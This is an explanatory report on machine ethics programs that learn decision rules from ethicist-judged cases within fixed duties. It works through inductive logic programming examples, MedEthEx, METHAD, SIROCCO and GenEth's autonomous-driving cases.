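# How robots learn ethics from chosen cases under fixed principles

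## Learning ethics from cases: the basic ideas

Machine ethics is the attempt to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. In one branch, people, usually ethicists, describe dilemmas and say which action is right in each, and a program then looks for a general rule that fits their answers. A framework of duties, values or axioms limits which rules the program can find, and it is fixed before the learning starts. Researchers have built medical advisers and care robots this way since the mid-2000s, and some now use language models to write robot rules from collected examples of harm.

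Suppose a robot in a care home brings a patient her tablets, and one morning she refuses them. The robot can accept the refusal, come back later and remind her, or call a nurse. The right choice depends on what the tablets are for, how long she can safely go without them, and whether she understands what she is refusing. An experienced nurse can make this choice without a formula, but a programmer has to give the robot some way to make it.

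When a robot has little autonomy and little sensitivity to its surroundings, its designers can go through the possible situations and program the behaviour they want in each. An article in Yale Scientific gives a refusal of medication as an example of a situation they can anticipate. This approach stops working once the robot has more freedom and meets a wider range of patients. It then needs a way to generalize from the situations its designers considered to ones they didn't.

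### Rules, examples, or both

*Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) divides the ways of giving machines ethics into three. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 ethical machines, calls this the most influential scheme in the field. In a top-down approach, designers give the machine moral principles to apply to situations. In a bottom-up approach, the machine acquires moral judgement from examples, feedback or experience. A hybrid approach combines the two. The hybrids relevant to this report learn from examples within duties, values or rules that someone fixed beforehand.

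The top-down approach is attractive because it is predictable, since the designers know the principles and can work out what follows from them. But it is hard to program. A utilitarian care robot would follow a short procedure, which Song and Yeung (2022) set out in *A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs*: list the options, calculate the expected utility of each, rank them, and choose the highest. To do this for even one refused tablet, the robot would have to estimate how likely a missed dose is to harm the patient, how much she minds being overruled, and whether she will trust the staff less next week. It would also need a common scale for all of these. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, suspect that no amount of engineering can solve this problem, because the consequences of any action have no end.

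Rules about duties are easier to compute. But "respect her refusals" and "protect her from harm" conflict when refusing the tablet could harm her, and Allen and colleagues complain that the principles philosophers propose often conflict like this or give no recommendation at all. Song and Yeung add two deeper worries. First, no moral theory has won general acceptance, so anyone who encodes one takes a side in an open dispute. Second, Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, denies that any general principle can capture how the relevant features of a situation interact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* traces this view to Aristotle, who held that no theory can fully address particular cases.

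A robot could instead learn all of its ethics from the bottom up. Wallach (2007) lists evolution, developmental psychology, theories of learning and plain engineering adjustment as the inspirations for this approach. A bottom-up care robot might train on thousands of refusals and what the nurses did about them. It could pick up distinctions that no one had ever written down, but also the nurses' habit of overruling patients they find difficult. Song and Yeung point out that a machine trained this way is not guaranteed to follow a principle even where the principle plainly applies, that people can hardly see why it acts as it does, and that a feature absent from the training data may decide the next case. Allen and colleagues doubt the developmental version because raising children is an unreliable way to produce moral adults, and they see no obvious reason to expect better results with machines.

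These arguments support combining the two approaches where situations are too varied to list and the stakes are too high to rely on training data alone. They don't show that a pure approach must fail everywhere, and the Yale Scientific robot manages with rules alone. Colin Allen, interviewed in *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), thought human moral agency already combined the two, often on different time scales, because people ask some questions before they act and have to return to the rest afterwards.

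More researchers have argued for hybrids than have built them. Hybrids make up a little under a quarter of the machines that Tolmeijer and colleagues classified, and more than half are top-down designs. Three years later, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) arranged the existing techniques along a continuum in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* and still found the popular ones at its two ends.

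### What moral philosophy supplies

The framework in these hybrids usually comes from W. D. Ross, a British philosopher who published *The Right and the Good* in 1930. Ross thought that people have several basic duties, among them to keep promises, to repair wrongs they have done, to help others and not to injure them. Each is a prima facie duty, meaning that it counts in favour of an action but other duties can outweigh it. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose should break the promise if she can prevent a serious accident by doing so. The promise still counts, but for less than preventing the accident. Ross gave no general formula for such conflicts and thought that people could reach only probable opinions about them, case by case. The learning systems try to fill this gap. Engineers have a near equivalent of prima facie duties in what Allen and colleagues call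 soft constraints, which a program may stretch in pursuit of other goals. Hard constraints are those it may never violate.

Tom Beauchamp and James Childress took a similar approach to medicine in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979. They proposed four principles: respect for autonomy (the patient's right to decide for herself), nonmaleficence (not harming her), beneficence (doing her good) and justice. These principles can also outweigh one another. The care-home refusal is a textbook conflict between autonomy and both nonmaleficence and beneficence. Many machine-ethics systems for medicine take their duties from this list.

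Casuistry starts from cases rather than principles. A casuist judges a new case by comparing it with settled ones and asking whether the differences matter. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin revived the method in the 1980s, after working with a United States commission on research with human subjects. They reported that its members agreed readily about particular cases while disagreeing about the principles behind them. If that experience is typical, people could agree on cases for teaching a machine without first agreeing on principles. The project site Machine Ethics describes a method that relies on such agreement. Researchers first establish cases on which people generally agree, then work out the relevant features and duties from those cases, and only then look for a principle that balances the duties when they conflict.

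In John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), a person compares her considered judgements about cases with her general principles. Where they conflict, she may revise either the principle or the judgement, and she continues until they are all coherent. A learning program typically changes only its rule to fit the cases and takes the verdicts on them as given, so the people who supplied the verdicts have to do any reconsidering.

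### Finding a rule that fits the cases

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a kind of machine learning that finds logical rules from examples. It needs positive examples, which the rule should cover, and negative examples, which it should leave out. A person can read the resulting rule.

Suppose the care robot has two duties, to prevent harm and to respect autonomy, and has to learn when to call the nurse rather than accept the refusal. (A third option, reminding the patient again, would have to be compared separately with each of these two.) Its designers describe each case with two whole numbers, called duty differentials, which measure how much more calling the nurse satisfies each duty than accepting the refusal does. In these cases, calling the nurse is better for preventing harm and worse for respecting autonomy, so the first number is positive and the second is negative. An ethicist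 then judges three training cases.

| Case | Harm differential | Autonomy differential | Ethicist's answer | Kind of example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-headed patient refuses a vitamin pill | +1 | −2 | Accept | Negative |
| Clear-headed patient refuses a heart tablet | +3 | −2 | Call | Positive |
| Confused patient refuses a vitamin pill | +1 | −1 | Call | Positive |

The program might begin with the broadest rule, "always call". This rule is complete because it covers both positive cases, but it isn't consistent because it also covers the negative one. The program therefore narrows the rule to require a harm differential of at least 2. This excludes the clear-headed vitamin refusal but also the confused patient, so the rule is now consistent but incomplete. The program keeps this clause and adds a second, an autonomy differential of at least −1, to cover the confused patient. The finished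 rule is to call the nurse if the harm differential is at least 2 or the autonomy differential is at least −1. It is complete and consistent because it covers every positive training case and no negative one.

The rule is also a bit silly. Suppose the confused patient turns down a second biscuit. The rule requires calling the nurse, even though this would prevent no harm (a differential of 0) and would override a muddled preference (−1). The three cases did not stop the program from concluding this, but a fourth case would have.

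A second problem, which is harder to spot, is that two rules can fit the training cases equally well but give different answers in a new case. Suppose a clear-headed patient refuses an antibiotic, with differentials of +2 and −2. Under the learned rule, the robot should call. If the 2 in the rule's first clause is changed to 3, the rule fits the three training cases just as well, but the robot should now accept the refusal. Which rule the program learns depends on whether it starts with a broad rule and narrows it, as above, or starts from the positive cases and widens. The ethicist doesn't make this choice and may not know that it exists.

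Calling a rule "complete and consistent" therefore means only that it reproduces the answers from which the program built it. Testing how well it does on other cases requires held-out cases, which the designers keep out of the training. Sometimes no complete and consistent rule exists. If a second ethicist thought that the robot should call the nurse about the clear-headed vitamin refusal, the same pair of numbers would be both a positive and a negative example, and no rule could fit both. Either one ethicist is wrong or the description leaves out something they disagree about, perhaps a third duty. Tolmeijer and colleagues say that learning of any kind requires consistent labels and a description of the right properties of the data.

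Song and Yeung object that hybrids which learn how to prioritise prima facie duties inherit the faults of machine learning, since nobody knows the parameters behind the ranking and the ranking may reflect ordinary people's prejudices. This objection would be strong against a neural network trained on public opinion, but it is weak against ILP. The parameters in the toy rule are 2 and −1, which anyone can read, and the judgements came from an ethicist (though she may have prejudices of her own). Song and Yeung also object that there is no good reason to think a theory of prima facie duties is better than its rivals. This objection still holds, because learning the priorities among the duties doesn't provide such a reason.

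### Two systems that learn no explicit rule

A machine can use cases without extracting a principle from them. Bruce McLaren's SIROCCO, a program he described in 2003, does this for engineering ethics. It stores cases that the National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States had already decided under its code of ethics. For example, an engineer might find that a building is unsafe after promising the client confidentiality. The user describes the facts in a restricted language made for the program, which compares them with its stored cases and returns the code provisions and past cases that look most relevant. The program leaves the decision to the engineer.

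Tolmeijer and colleagues list SIROCCO in a table among systems that provide judgements, although their own summary describes retrieval. In the care home, a robot built like SIROCCO could show the nurse three earlier refusals and the relevant passage in the guidelines, but it could not work out on its own whether to wake her at three in the morning. SIROCCO's method is closer to casuistry than anything ILP produces, because it returns to the old cases for each new question and never replaces them with a general rule.

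Marcello Guarini's 2006 neural network does reach verdicts. Guarini trained it on cases of killing and of letting die, each with an answer attached, and then tested whether it could classify new cases. The network contains no statement of when killing is permissible, and whatever it learned is stored in numerical connection weights. Guarini was testing Dancy's suggestion that networks like this might show how people can judge situations without relying on principles. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini (2010) uses more networks of this kind to raise concerns about that suggestion.

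This design makes a care robot's decisions hard to explain. If the patient's daughter asks why the robot called the nurse, the staff can point to the training cases and the verdict, but they can't explain how the robot got from one to the other. With the ILP rule, they can at least show her the line that applied, and she can challenge it.

### Four questions to ask of any such system

To understand what it means that a machine "learned ethics from cases", we need to ask several questions, starting with who chose the cases. In the toy example, somebody left out the biscuit case, and the learned rule got that case wrong.

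The cases also need someone to judge them, and Tolmeijer and colleagues find a problem with each standard they consider for right answers: ordinary people's moral views vary between cultures, experts disagree on fundamental issues, and the law doesn't cover most everyday conduct. The choice of standard affects what the machine learns. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) point out that "values" can mean what people happen to prefer or ethical principles that one can reasonably defend, and that we find out about the two in different ways. A robot trained on what patients like has learned their preferences, even if its makers call the result ethics.

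The third question is what the designers fixed before learning began. The toy robot's designers fixed the two duties, the whole-number scale, the numbers given to each case, the pair of actions being compared, and the form a rule can take. SIROCCO's designer fixed the code of ethics, the stored cases, and the language for describing them.

The last is what the system itself learned. SIROCCO learned no principle at all, and Guarini's network learned a set of weights that nobody can read as a principle. The toy robot learned two thresholds and the "or" between them. Whether learning that much is enough to make a method a hybrid is disputed for the work of Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson. Their GenEth program builds its duties and its principle in dialogue with ethicists. Tolmeijer and colleagues classify GenEth as a hybrid, but they classify the Andersons' eldercare system, which applies duties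 interpreted in the Andersons' earlier work, as top-down.

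## Two medical ethics advisers trained on cases: MedEthEx and METHAD

MedEthEx is a program that advises health workers on a single dilemma. When a competent adult patient refuses a treatment they have recommended, should they accept his decision as final or try again to change his mind? Computer scientists Michael Anderson and Chris Armen and philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson built the program in 2005 and 2006. It bases its advice on a rule it learned from four training cases.

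The three had started with Jeremy, a purely top-down program based on Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. The user estimates how pleasant or unpleasant an action would be for each person it affects, on a scale from +2 to −2, and how likely that effect is. Jeremy turns the likelihood into 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, multiplies the two numbers for each person, and recommends the action with the highest total. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) approved of the arithmetic but not the theory, because it can permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. They preferred Ross's prima facie duties, but worried that people without a formula for resolving conflicts between duties would rationalize whatever they felt like doing. With MedEthEx, they tried to supply such a formula for one kind of conflict.

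Utilitarians need not accept this starting point. The Andersons also defend Ross's theory by arguing that it allows for "needed exceptions" to single principles. Lucas and Comstock (2015), in *Do machines have prima facie duties?*, reply that this begs the question, since a utilitarian denies that the exceptions are needed. They defend a form of utilitarianism that requires good enough consequences rather than the best ones.

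### One dilemma, eighteen cases

The program uses three of Beauchamp and Childress's four principles: nonmaleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy. Anderson and colleagues chose medicine partly because this list is shorter than Ross's and because they thought biomedical ethicists agreed more than other applied ethicists did.

An ethicist scores each of the two actions on each duty with a whole number from −2, for a serious violation, to +2, for the fullest satisfaction. For nonmaleficence, −2 means that the action will probably lead to severe, preventable harm, and +2 means that it will probably prevent severe harm. The ethicist scores beneficence in the same way, by gains and losses in the patient's quality of life.

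Autonomy has only three possible values. Trying again always scores −1, because it challenges the patient's wishes without overriding them. Accepting scores +2 if the health worker believes the patient's decision is fully autonomous and +1 if she doesn't. For the decision to be fully autonomous, the patient must understand his condition and what will probably happen without treatment. He must also be reasonably free of outside pressure, such as a lack of money, and of inner pressure, such as pain, irrational fear or the effects of medication.

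This leaves 18 possible cases (3 × 3 × 2), since the harm can be none, some or severe, the benefit none, some or large, and the decision either fully autonomous or not. Anderson and colleagues based the right answers on *Deciding for Others*, a 1989 book by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and on the views of their team's ethicist, which they describe as reflecting a general consensus.

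They picked four of the 18 for training. In one, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, although the infection will probably kill him without it. His decision is fully autonomous, so the health worker should accept it. In another, a patient has a virus that has to run its course. He has heard false rumours about the safety of a medicine that would only ease some symptoms, so he refuses it. His decision isn't fully autonomous, but so little is at stake that the health worker should accept it too.

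She should try again with a patient who has incurable cancer but has convinced himself that he doesn't, and who refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months with little pain. She should also try again with a patient who refuses simple, safe surgery to remove a large growth from his face. The growth has damaged his career and social life, and his doctor thinks he is refusing out of depression.

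Each set of three numbers in the table gives the values for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, in that order. The differentials are the right action's scores minus the wrong action's scores.

| Refused treatment | Trying again | Accepting | Right action | Differentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept | −4, −4, +3 |
| Virus medicine | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept | 0, −2, +2 |
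| Chemotherapy | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again | +2, +2, −2 |
| Facial surgery | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again | 0, +4, −2 |

### From four cases to a rule

MedEthEx uses ILP to learn when one action is preferable to another. Each of the table's four rows is a positive example. Swapping the two actions in a row reverses the signs and produces a negative example, which gives four negative examples: (+4, +4, −3), (0, +2, −2), (−2, −2, +2) and (0, −4, +2).

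Each clause of the rule sets a lower bound for each of the three differentials. A bound of −4 excludes nothing, since no differential can be lower. For each positive example, the program finds the loosest bounds that include the example and exclude all four negative examples.

In the antibiotic case, the differentials for nonmaleficence and beneficence are already as low as they can go, so only the bound on autonomy can exclude cases. The highest autonomy differential among the negative examples is +2, so the program requires at least +3 and leaves the other two duties unconstrained. In this dilemma, only accepting a fully autonomous refusal reaches +3.

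The virus case needs three bounds. The swapped chemotherapy case (−2, −2, +2) differs from it only in nonmaleficence, so the program requires at least −1 for that duty. The swapped surgery case (0, −4, +2) differs from it only in beneficence, which gives a bound of −3. A bound of −1 on autonomy excludes the other two negative examples. Together, these bounds mean that the health worker should accept a refusal that isn't fully autonomous if neither harm nor a large benefit is at stake.

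For the chemotherapy case, the program has to exclude the swapped virus case (0, +2, −2). The two differ only in nonmaleficence, so the program requires a nonmaleficence differential of at least +1. The surgery case differs from the same negative example only in beneficence, so the program requires a beneficence differential of at least +3. Both clauses also require an autonomy differential of at least −2, which rules out challenging a fully autonomous decision.

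An action is preferable if it satisfies any one of the four clauses. Anderson and colleagues summarize the result as a rule that a health worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve either any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence.

A health worker can use MedEthEx without thinking in differentials. She answers questions about the patient, and each answer leads to another question or to a score for one of the duties. The designers based these questions on what ethicists had told them about the dilemma. Under the learned rule, a fully autonomous refusal decides the case, so much of the difficulty is left to the health worker, who must judge whether the refusal is fully autonomous. Anderson and colleagues preferred an adviser to an autonomous machine for the time being, partly because a person can supply this kind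 of information and partly because an adviser can leave to people the cases on which experts disagree.

### What the four cases establish

The rule also gave the right answer in the 14 cases that the program had not seen, which Anderson and colleagues took as support for their whole approach. Four training cases were enough, but most of the 14 were easy. Twelve of the answers follow from the training cases by a single inference, which Anderson and colleagues call commonsense: if an action is preferable, it remains preferable when the reasons for it get stronger or the reasons against it get weaker. For example, if accepting a fully autonomous patient's decision is right when he will probably die, it is surely right when he will only be uncomfortable. A particularist like Dancy might not grant even this inference.

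In the remaining two cases, the patient's refusal is not fully autonomous and risks some harm or severe harm, but no improvement in quality of life is at stake. None of the training cases involved harm without a loss of benefit. The program inferred that harm alone was enough to justify challenging the refusal, and the ethicists agreed.

These two cases matter for the first philosophical claim that Anderson and colleagues make about the rule. They say it supports Ross's view that violations of nonmaleficence should carry more weight than violations of beneficence, and the finished rule does treat the two differently, since slight harm justifies a challenge and a slight loss of benefit doesn't. But the four training cases don't require this difference. They also fit a rule that gives harm and benefit equal weight, under which the health worker should challenge a refusal that isn't fully autonomous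 whenever the harm and the benefit at stake, each scored from 0 to 2, add up to at least 2. The program arrived at the other rule because it is biased toward constraining as few duties as possible, as Anderson and colleagues acknowledge. The support for Ross therefore comes from what the ethicists thought about slight harm on its own, and they could have been asked about that directly.

The other claim is that the result lends credence to Rawls's reflective equilibrium, because the team abstracted a principle from judgements about some cases and then tested it on others. This was at most half of Rawls's method, since neither the judgements nor the principle was revised. The test judgements also came from the same book and ethicist as the training judgements. The Andersons first added a comparison with other ethicists in GenEth, and called it an Ethical Turing Test.

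The rule could be a good one whether the program discovered it or the designers had in effect built it in.

### Why fixed weights fail

A simpler design would give each duty a fixed weight, multiply each differential by its duty's weight, and choose the action with the higher total. Anderson and colleagues rejected this because they thought linear weights could not express how the duties relate to one another. They suspected that these relations might be odd, and that the duties might not even have a consistent ranking. ILP makes fewer assumptions about how the duties relate.

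They assert that linear weights fail without proving it in the article, but their four training cases supply a proof. Let *N*, *B* and *A* be the weights of nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. For the right action to come out ahead in every case, the weights have to satisfy four conditions:

- Antibiotic: 3*A* > 4*N* + 4*B*
- Chemotherapy: 2*N* + 2*B* > 2*A*
- Virus medicine: 2*A* > 2*B*
- Facial surgery: 4*B* > 2*A*

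No set of weights can satisfy all four conditions, because together they require *A* to be both negative and positive. The chemotherapy condition makes *N* + *B* greater than *A*. The antibiotic condition then makes 3*A* greater than 4*A*, so *A* must be negative. But the virus condition makes *A* greater than *B*, and the surgery condition makes 2*B* greater than *A*. These last two conditions make 2*A* greater than *A*, so *A* must be positive.

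The proof depends on the scale, however. Accepting a fully autonomous refusal has an autonomy differential of 3, and accepting any other refusal has one of 2. That is a small difference for something that is supposed to outweigh a patient's life. Suppose the designers had used 13 and 3 instead, with weights of 2 for nonmaleficence, 1 for beneficence and 1 for autonomy. Harm and benefit can then contribute at most 12, so a fully autonomous refusal always wins. When the refusal isn't fully autonomous, either slight harm or a large benefit contributes 4, which outweighs 3, while a slight benefit contributes only 2. These weights reproduce all 18 verdicts. So the proof is sound for the scale that Anderson and colleagues chose, but it doesn't show that the ethicists were doing something more complicated than weighing.

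### METHAD: a hand-drawn map with learned weights

A team at the Technical University of Munich returned to weights sixteen years later. In *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) call the Andersons' program pioneering but point out that it handles only one dilemma, in which the law already protects a competent patient's right to refuse. Hospital ethics committees also face cases involving abortion, children who can't consent, and families who demand futile treatment. The team's program, METHAD (short for Medical Ethics Advisor), tries to cover this range. For each case, it advises whether to go ahead with a medical intervention.

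METHAD is a fuzzy cognitive map, a graph whose nodes stand for concepts and whose links stand for causal influences between them. Some nodes stand for facts about the case, such as whether the patient can make the decision. Others stand for principles, such as autonomy, and one holds the final recommendation. A link can be positive or negative, and its weight sets the strength of the influence. For example, the patient's ability to decide raises the value of the autonomy node, while a fall in the patient's quality of life lowers the value of the nonmaleficence node.

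To update a node, the program multiplies the value of each node that influences it by the weight of the link, adds the results, and uses an S-shaped curve to turn the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that the link to autonomy from decisional capacity has a weight of 0.8 and the one from adulthood 0.6. For a competent adult the sum is 1.4, which the logistic function, a common S-shaped curve, turns into 0.80. If the patient loses the capacity to decide, the sum falls to 0.6 and the value of the autonomy node to about 0.65. The node then passes its value along its own links, and the program repeats the process until the numbers settle. A final recommendation near 1 strongly favours the intervention and one near 0 strongly opposes it.

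The team's ethicists decided which concepts to include and which to connect, and the programmers encoded these decisions in a map of 21 nodes and 54 links. A genetic algorithm derived the weights from cases. It starts with a pool of random sets of weights, keeps the sets whose recommendations come closest to the given answers, and combines them into a new generation, with an occasional random change for variety. It repeats these steps until the results are good enough or stop improving.

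Meier and colleagues present METHAD's map as a compromise between a deep neural network and the Andersons' kind of logic (which they misname "integer logic programming"). A deep neural network needs far more cases than they could collect, and nobody can say what its nodes mean. They thought that the logic worked poorly on cases that are not clear-cut and would need a long list of convoluted rules to cover so many factors. In METHAD, an ethicist can look up the learned weight of any link and check whether its direction and strength make sense, but the map doesn't contain a principle for her to read.

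Each METHAD case has twenty inputs. The user enters how much the intervention might lengthen the patient's life or improve its quality, how likely this is, what harm it might do, and how much risk the patient will accept. If the patient can't decide for himself, the user also enters how well his advance directive fits the situation, or how well the person deciding for him knows his wishes. There are two grades of partial capacity between "fully capable" and "not capable", although doctors usually treat capacity as all or nothing. The team left out Beauchamp and Childress's fourth principle, justice, because countries and philosophers disagree about how to distribute medical resources fairly. Users have to settle questions of cost or scarcity themselves.

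### Sixty-nine cases from casebooks

Meier and colleagues considered three sources of right answers. They rejected court judgments because judges consider matters that have no place in medical ethics, and public surveys because a survey can't convey the detail of a clinical case. They chose the kind of case that clinical ethics committees review, and took 69 cases from seven published collections rather than from their own hospital, to reduce the influence of local habits. The collection often suggested a solution, and when it didn't, the team's ethicists specified what a committee would most likely decide. METHAD therefore learned to imitate committees' decisions, which Meier and colleagues acknowledge are not objective moral truths.

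They also added copies of the cases, each with one value changed, so that the algorithm could learn which factors made a difference.

METHAD's developers divided the cases into three parts, trained it on two and tested it on the third, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. Because a genetic algorithm gives somewhat different results every time, they trained ten models on each division and averaged the results. A recommendation of 0.5 or more counted as a yes.

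| Kind of case | Number | Agreement in training | Agreement in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning of life, pregnancy, abortion | 8 | 82% | 68% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 94% | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 97% | 75% |
| Refusal of treatment | 11 | 100% | 92% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 87% | 60% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 95% | 83% |
| Mental health | 3 | 68% | 27% |
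| All cases | 69 | 92% | 75% |

Meier and colleagues call these results promising for such a small dataset, but say that METHAD would need hundreds more cases. The drop from 92% to 75% is not surprising, since the algorithm had 54 weights to adjust and about 46 original cases to learn from. The 75% is harder to judge because the article doesn't give the share of cases in which treatment was the right answer, so readers can't tell how well a program that always recommended treatment would have done. The yes-or-no count can also mislead. If METHAD gives 0.45 and the ethicists give 0.6, they almost agree but the case counts as an error, whereas 0.55 against 1.0 counts as a success.

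METHAD had at first gone most clearly wrong on refusals, the cases with the best figures in the table. When competent patients refused highly beneficial treatment, as Jehovah's Witnesses do when they refuse blood transfusions, its recommendations were consistently between 0.3 and 0.6 too favourable to treating them against their will. In many of the training cases, treatment was recommended when it offered a large gain in life expectancy with few side effects, and the algorithm had not learned that autonomy can override this. The team reduced the error by adding more altered cases in which autonomy was decisive.

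### Doubts about using it

Meier and colleagues do not intend METHAD to be used unsupervised in the foreseeable future. They suggest using it to train medical students and ethicists, and perhaps to give patients and relatives informal guidance on matters too minor for a committee. They can also imagine a more mature system helping in an emergency that requires more decisions than people could make in time.

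Meier and colleagues give several reasons for caution about METHAD. An unrepresentative choice of cases could make its advice discriminatory. The twenty inputs may also omit something important. If the interface had no place to enter a loss in quality of life, for example, METHAD would learn to recommend any treatment that prolonged life enough, even an excruciating one. The advice is also only as good as Beauchamp and Childress's principles, which some ethicists think are too narrow a basis for morality. Although METHAD can plot how each recommendation developed, Meier and colleagues concede that its reasoning is more opaque than a good discussion among ethicists. They also ask whether such decisions should depend on empathy and human contact rather than calculation.

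Meier, Hein and colleagues' project website, *METHAD*, lists 26 commentaries on these questions by other ethicists and engineers, together with a technical paper and a reply on whether applying machine intelligence to ethical decisions is desirable at all. But the evidence on performance has hardly grown. *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making* (Meier and Hein, 2023), presented at a conference on computer ethics, describes the same design, reports no new results, and again recommends it only for support and teaching. The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI) in Munich funded the work and now lists it as finished on its own *METHAD* page. That page also names reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, among the methods tested, so the genetic algorithm was not the only candidate.

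### Constructed and clinical cases

The Andersons and Armen wrote or selected each training case to show one combination of duties. This is an efficient way to teach a program. A single case, the antibiotic refusal, was enough for MedEthEx to learn that a fully autonomous decision outweighs everything else. METHAD's casebooks also contained refusals, but autonomy was one influence among many in them, and the algorithm did not learn this until the team constructed cases to make the point. Its difficulty resembles the problem with linear weights, since in both a large enough medical benefit can outvote the patient. (The proof itself doesn't carry over to METHAD, because the S-shaped curves make the map nonlinear.)

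Clinical cases are better at revealing what the designers have overlooked. Nobody working only with MedEthEx's 18 combinations would discover that an advance directive can be too vague to apply, or that a child's parents may want to stop a treatment that is working. But the published cases are not a representative sample of what happens in hospitals. Their editors presumably chose them because they were instructive, so a casebook is unlikely to include an ordinary disagreement that a nurse resolves quickly.

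Someone has to turn either kind of case into numbers, and a small difference in the scores can matter a great deal. In the chemotherapy case, MedEthEx's designers scored dying a few months early as some harm rather than severe harm. If they had scored it as severe and changed nothing else, the program would have set a looser bound when it learned from the virus case. The resulting rule would then contradict itself when a refusal isn't fully autonomous and risks only slight harm, with little or no benefit at stake. It would rank accepting the refusal and trying again each above the other. One more training case would remove the contradiction, but someone would first have to notice it.

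A careful designer can check every answer when there are only 18 combinations, but with twenty inputs, many of them graded, she has to know which cases to check. The Munich team found METHAD's error about refusals in a situation that textbooks for medical students often use as an example, and most ethicists agree on the answer.

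## GenEth: building duties and a principle in dialogue with ethicists

The designers of MedEthEx chose its three duties, and the scale for scoring each, before they gave it any cases. *GENETH*, a 2013 workshop paper by Anderson and Anderson, acknowledges that such assumptions had biased what their earlier programs could learn. Their new program, GenEth, starts with no duties. An ethicist enters cases one at a time and says what matters morally in each. From her answers, the program builds a list of duties, a scale for each duty, and a principle that fits all the cases so far. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes the program more fully and compares its answers with those of other ethicists. They published a journal version in 2018.

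GenEth produces principles that engineers can put into other machines, as the Andersons did with a care robot. They wanted a consensus of ethicists behind each principle, and they thought people are more likely to agree on how machines ought to treat us than on how we ought to treat one another. Where ethicists disagree, they said, a machine shouldn't be making the decision. Entering the cases into GenEth can still show whether the ethicists disagree about which features matter, how far a feature is present, or how much weight it should get.

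### How GenEth describes a dilemma

A feature is something about an action that matters ethically, such as the harm it does or the respect it shows for someone's autonomy. GenEth represents each feature as a whole number, which is positive if the action has the feature and negative if it doesn't.

Every feature comes with a duty either to minimize it (as with harm) or to maximize it (as with respect for autonomy). As in MedEthEx, an action scores above zero on a duty it satisfies and below zero on one it violates. The score on a duty to maximize equals the feature's value, while a duty to minimize reverses the sign, so an action with a harm of +2 scores −2 on the duty to minimize harm.

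GenEth represents an action only as a list of its scores on all the duties. A case is a list of duty differentials, which are the right action's scores minus the wrong action's. Swapping the two actions gives a negative case, as in MedEthEx.

A principle tells the machine when one action is preferable to another. It has the form

*p*(*a*₁, *a*₂) ← (Δ*d*₁ ≥ *v*₁₁ ∧ … ∧ Δ*d*ₘ ≥ *v*₁ₘ) ∨ … ∨ (Δ*d*₁ ≥ *v*ₙ₁ ∧ … ∧ Δ*d*ₘ ≥ *v*ₙₘ)

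where Δ*d*₁ is the differential for the first duty and *v*₁₁ is the lowest value that the first clause allows it. Each pair of brackets encloses one clause, ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". Action *a*₁ is therefore preferable to *a*₂ if the differentials reach every lower bound in at least one clause. MedEthEx's rule had the same form.

GenEth starts without duties, but its designers had already settled what form a duty can take. A clause can set a minimum for a differential but never a maximum, so satisfying a duty better can never count against an action. A particularist would object that the pleasure someone takes in an act usually counts in its favour, but hardly does if the act is torture. An ethicist could handle this case in GenEth by entering innocent and cruel pleasure as separate features, but she would first have to see that the distinction was needed.

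### Six driving cases

Anderson and Anderson illustrate the program with a car that can take control from its driver. When the driver is speeding, straying out of the lane or about to hit something, the car has to decide whether to take over. It has five duties, all to be maximized: preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping within the speed limit, and preventing imminent harm to people.

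| Case | Right action | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Object ahead; the driver moves into a clear lane | Leave the driver in control | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. The driver drifts in and out of the lane; nothing ahead | Take control | 0 | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. The driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital | Leave the driver in control | 0 | 0 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
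| 4. Hay bale ahead and no way to change lanes; the driver starts to brake, but a vehicle close behind would hit the car | Take control | +1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +4 |
| 5. The driver is far over the speed limit for no apparent reason | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | +4 | 0 |
| 6. Person ahead and no way to change lanes; the driver hasn't braked and time is running out | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +2 |

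In Case 2, for example, taking control scores +1 for staying in lane and −1 for autonomy, while leaving the driver alone scores −1 and +1. Both actions score +1 for preventing a collision, so the differential for that duty is 0.

Some of the scores are odd. The harm differential is +2 when the car is about to run someone over, but +4 when a vehicle may hit it from behind. This doesn't change the principle that GenEth learns from the six cases, but it could matter if someone adds a case in which a smaller amount of harm has to be weighed against another duty.

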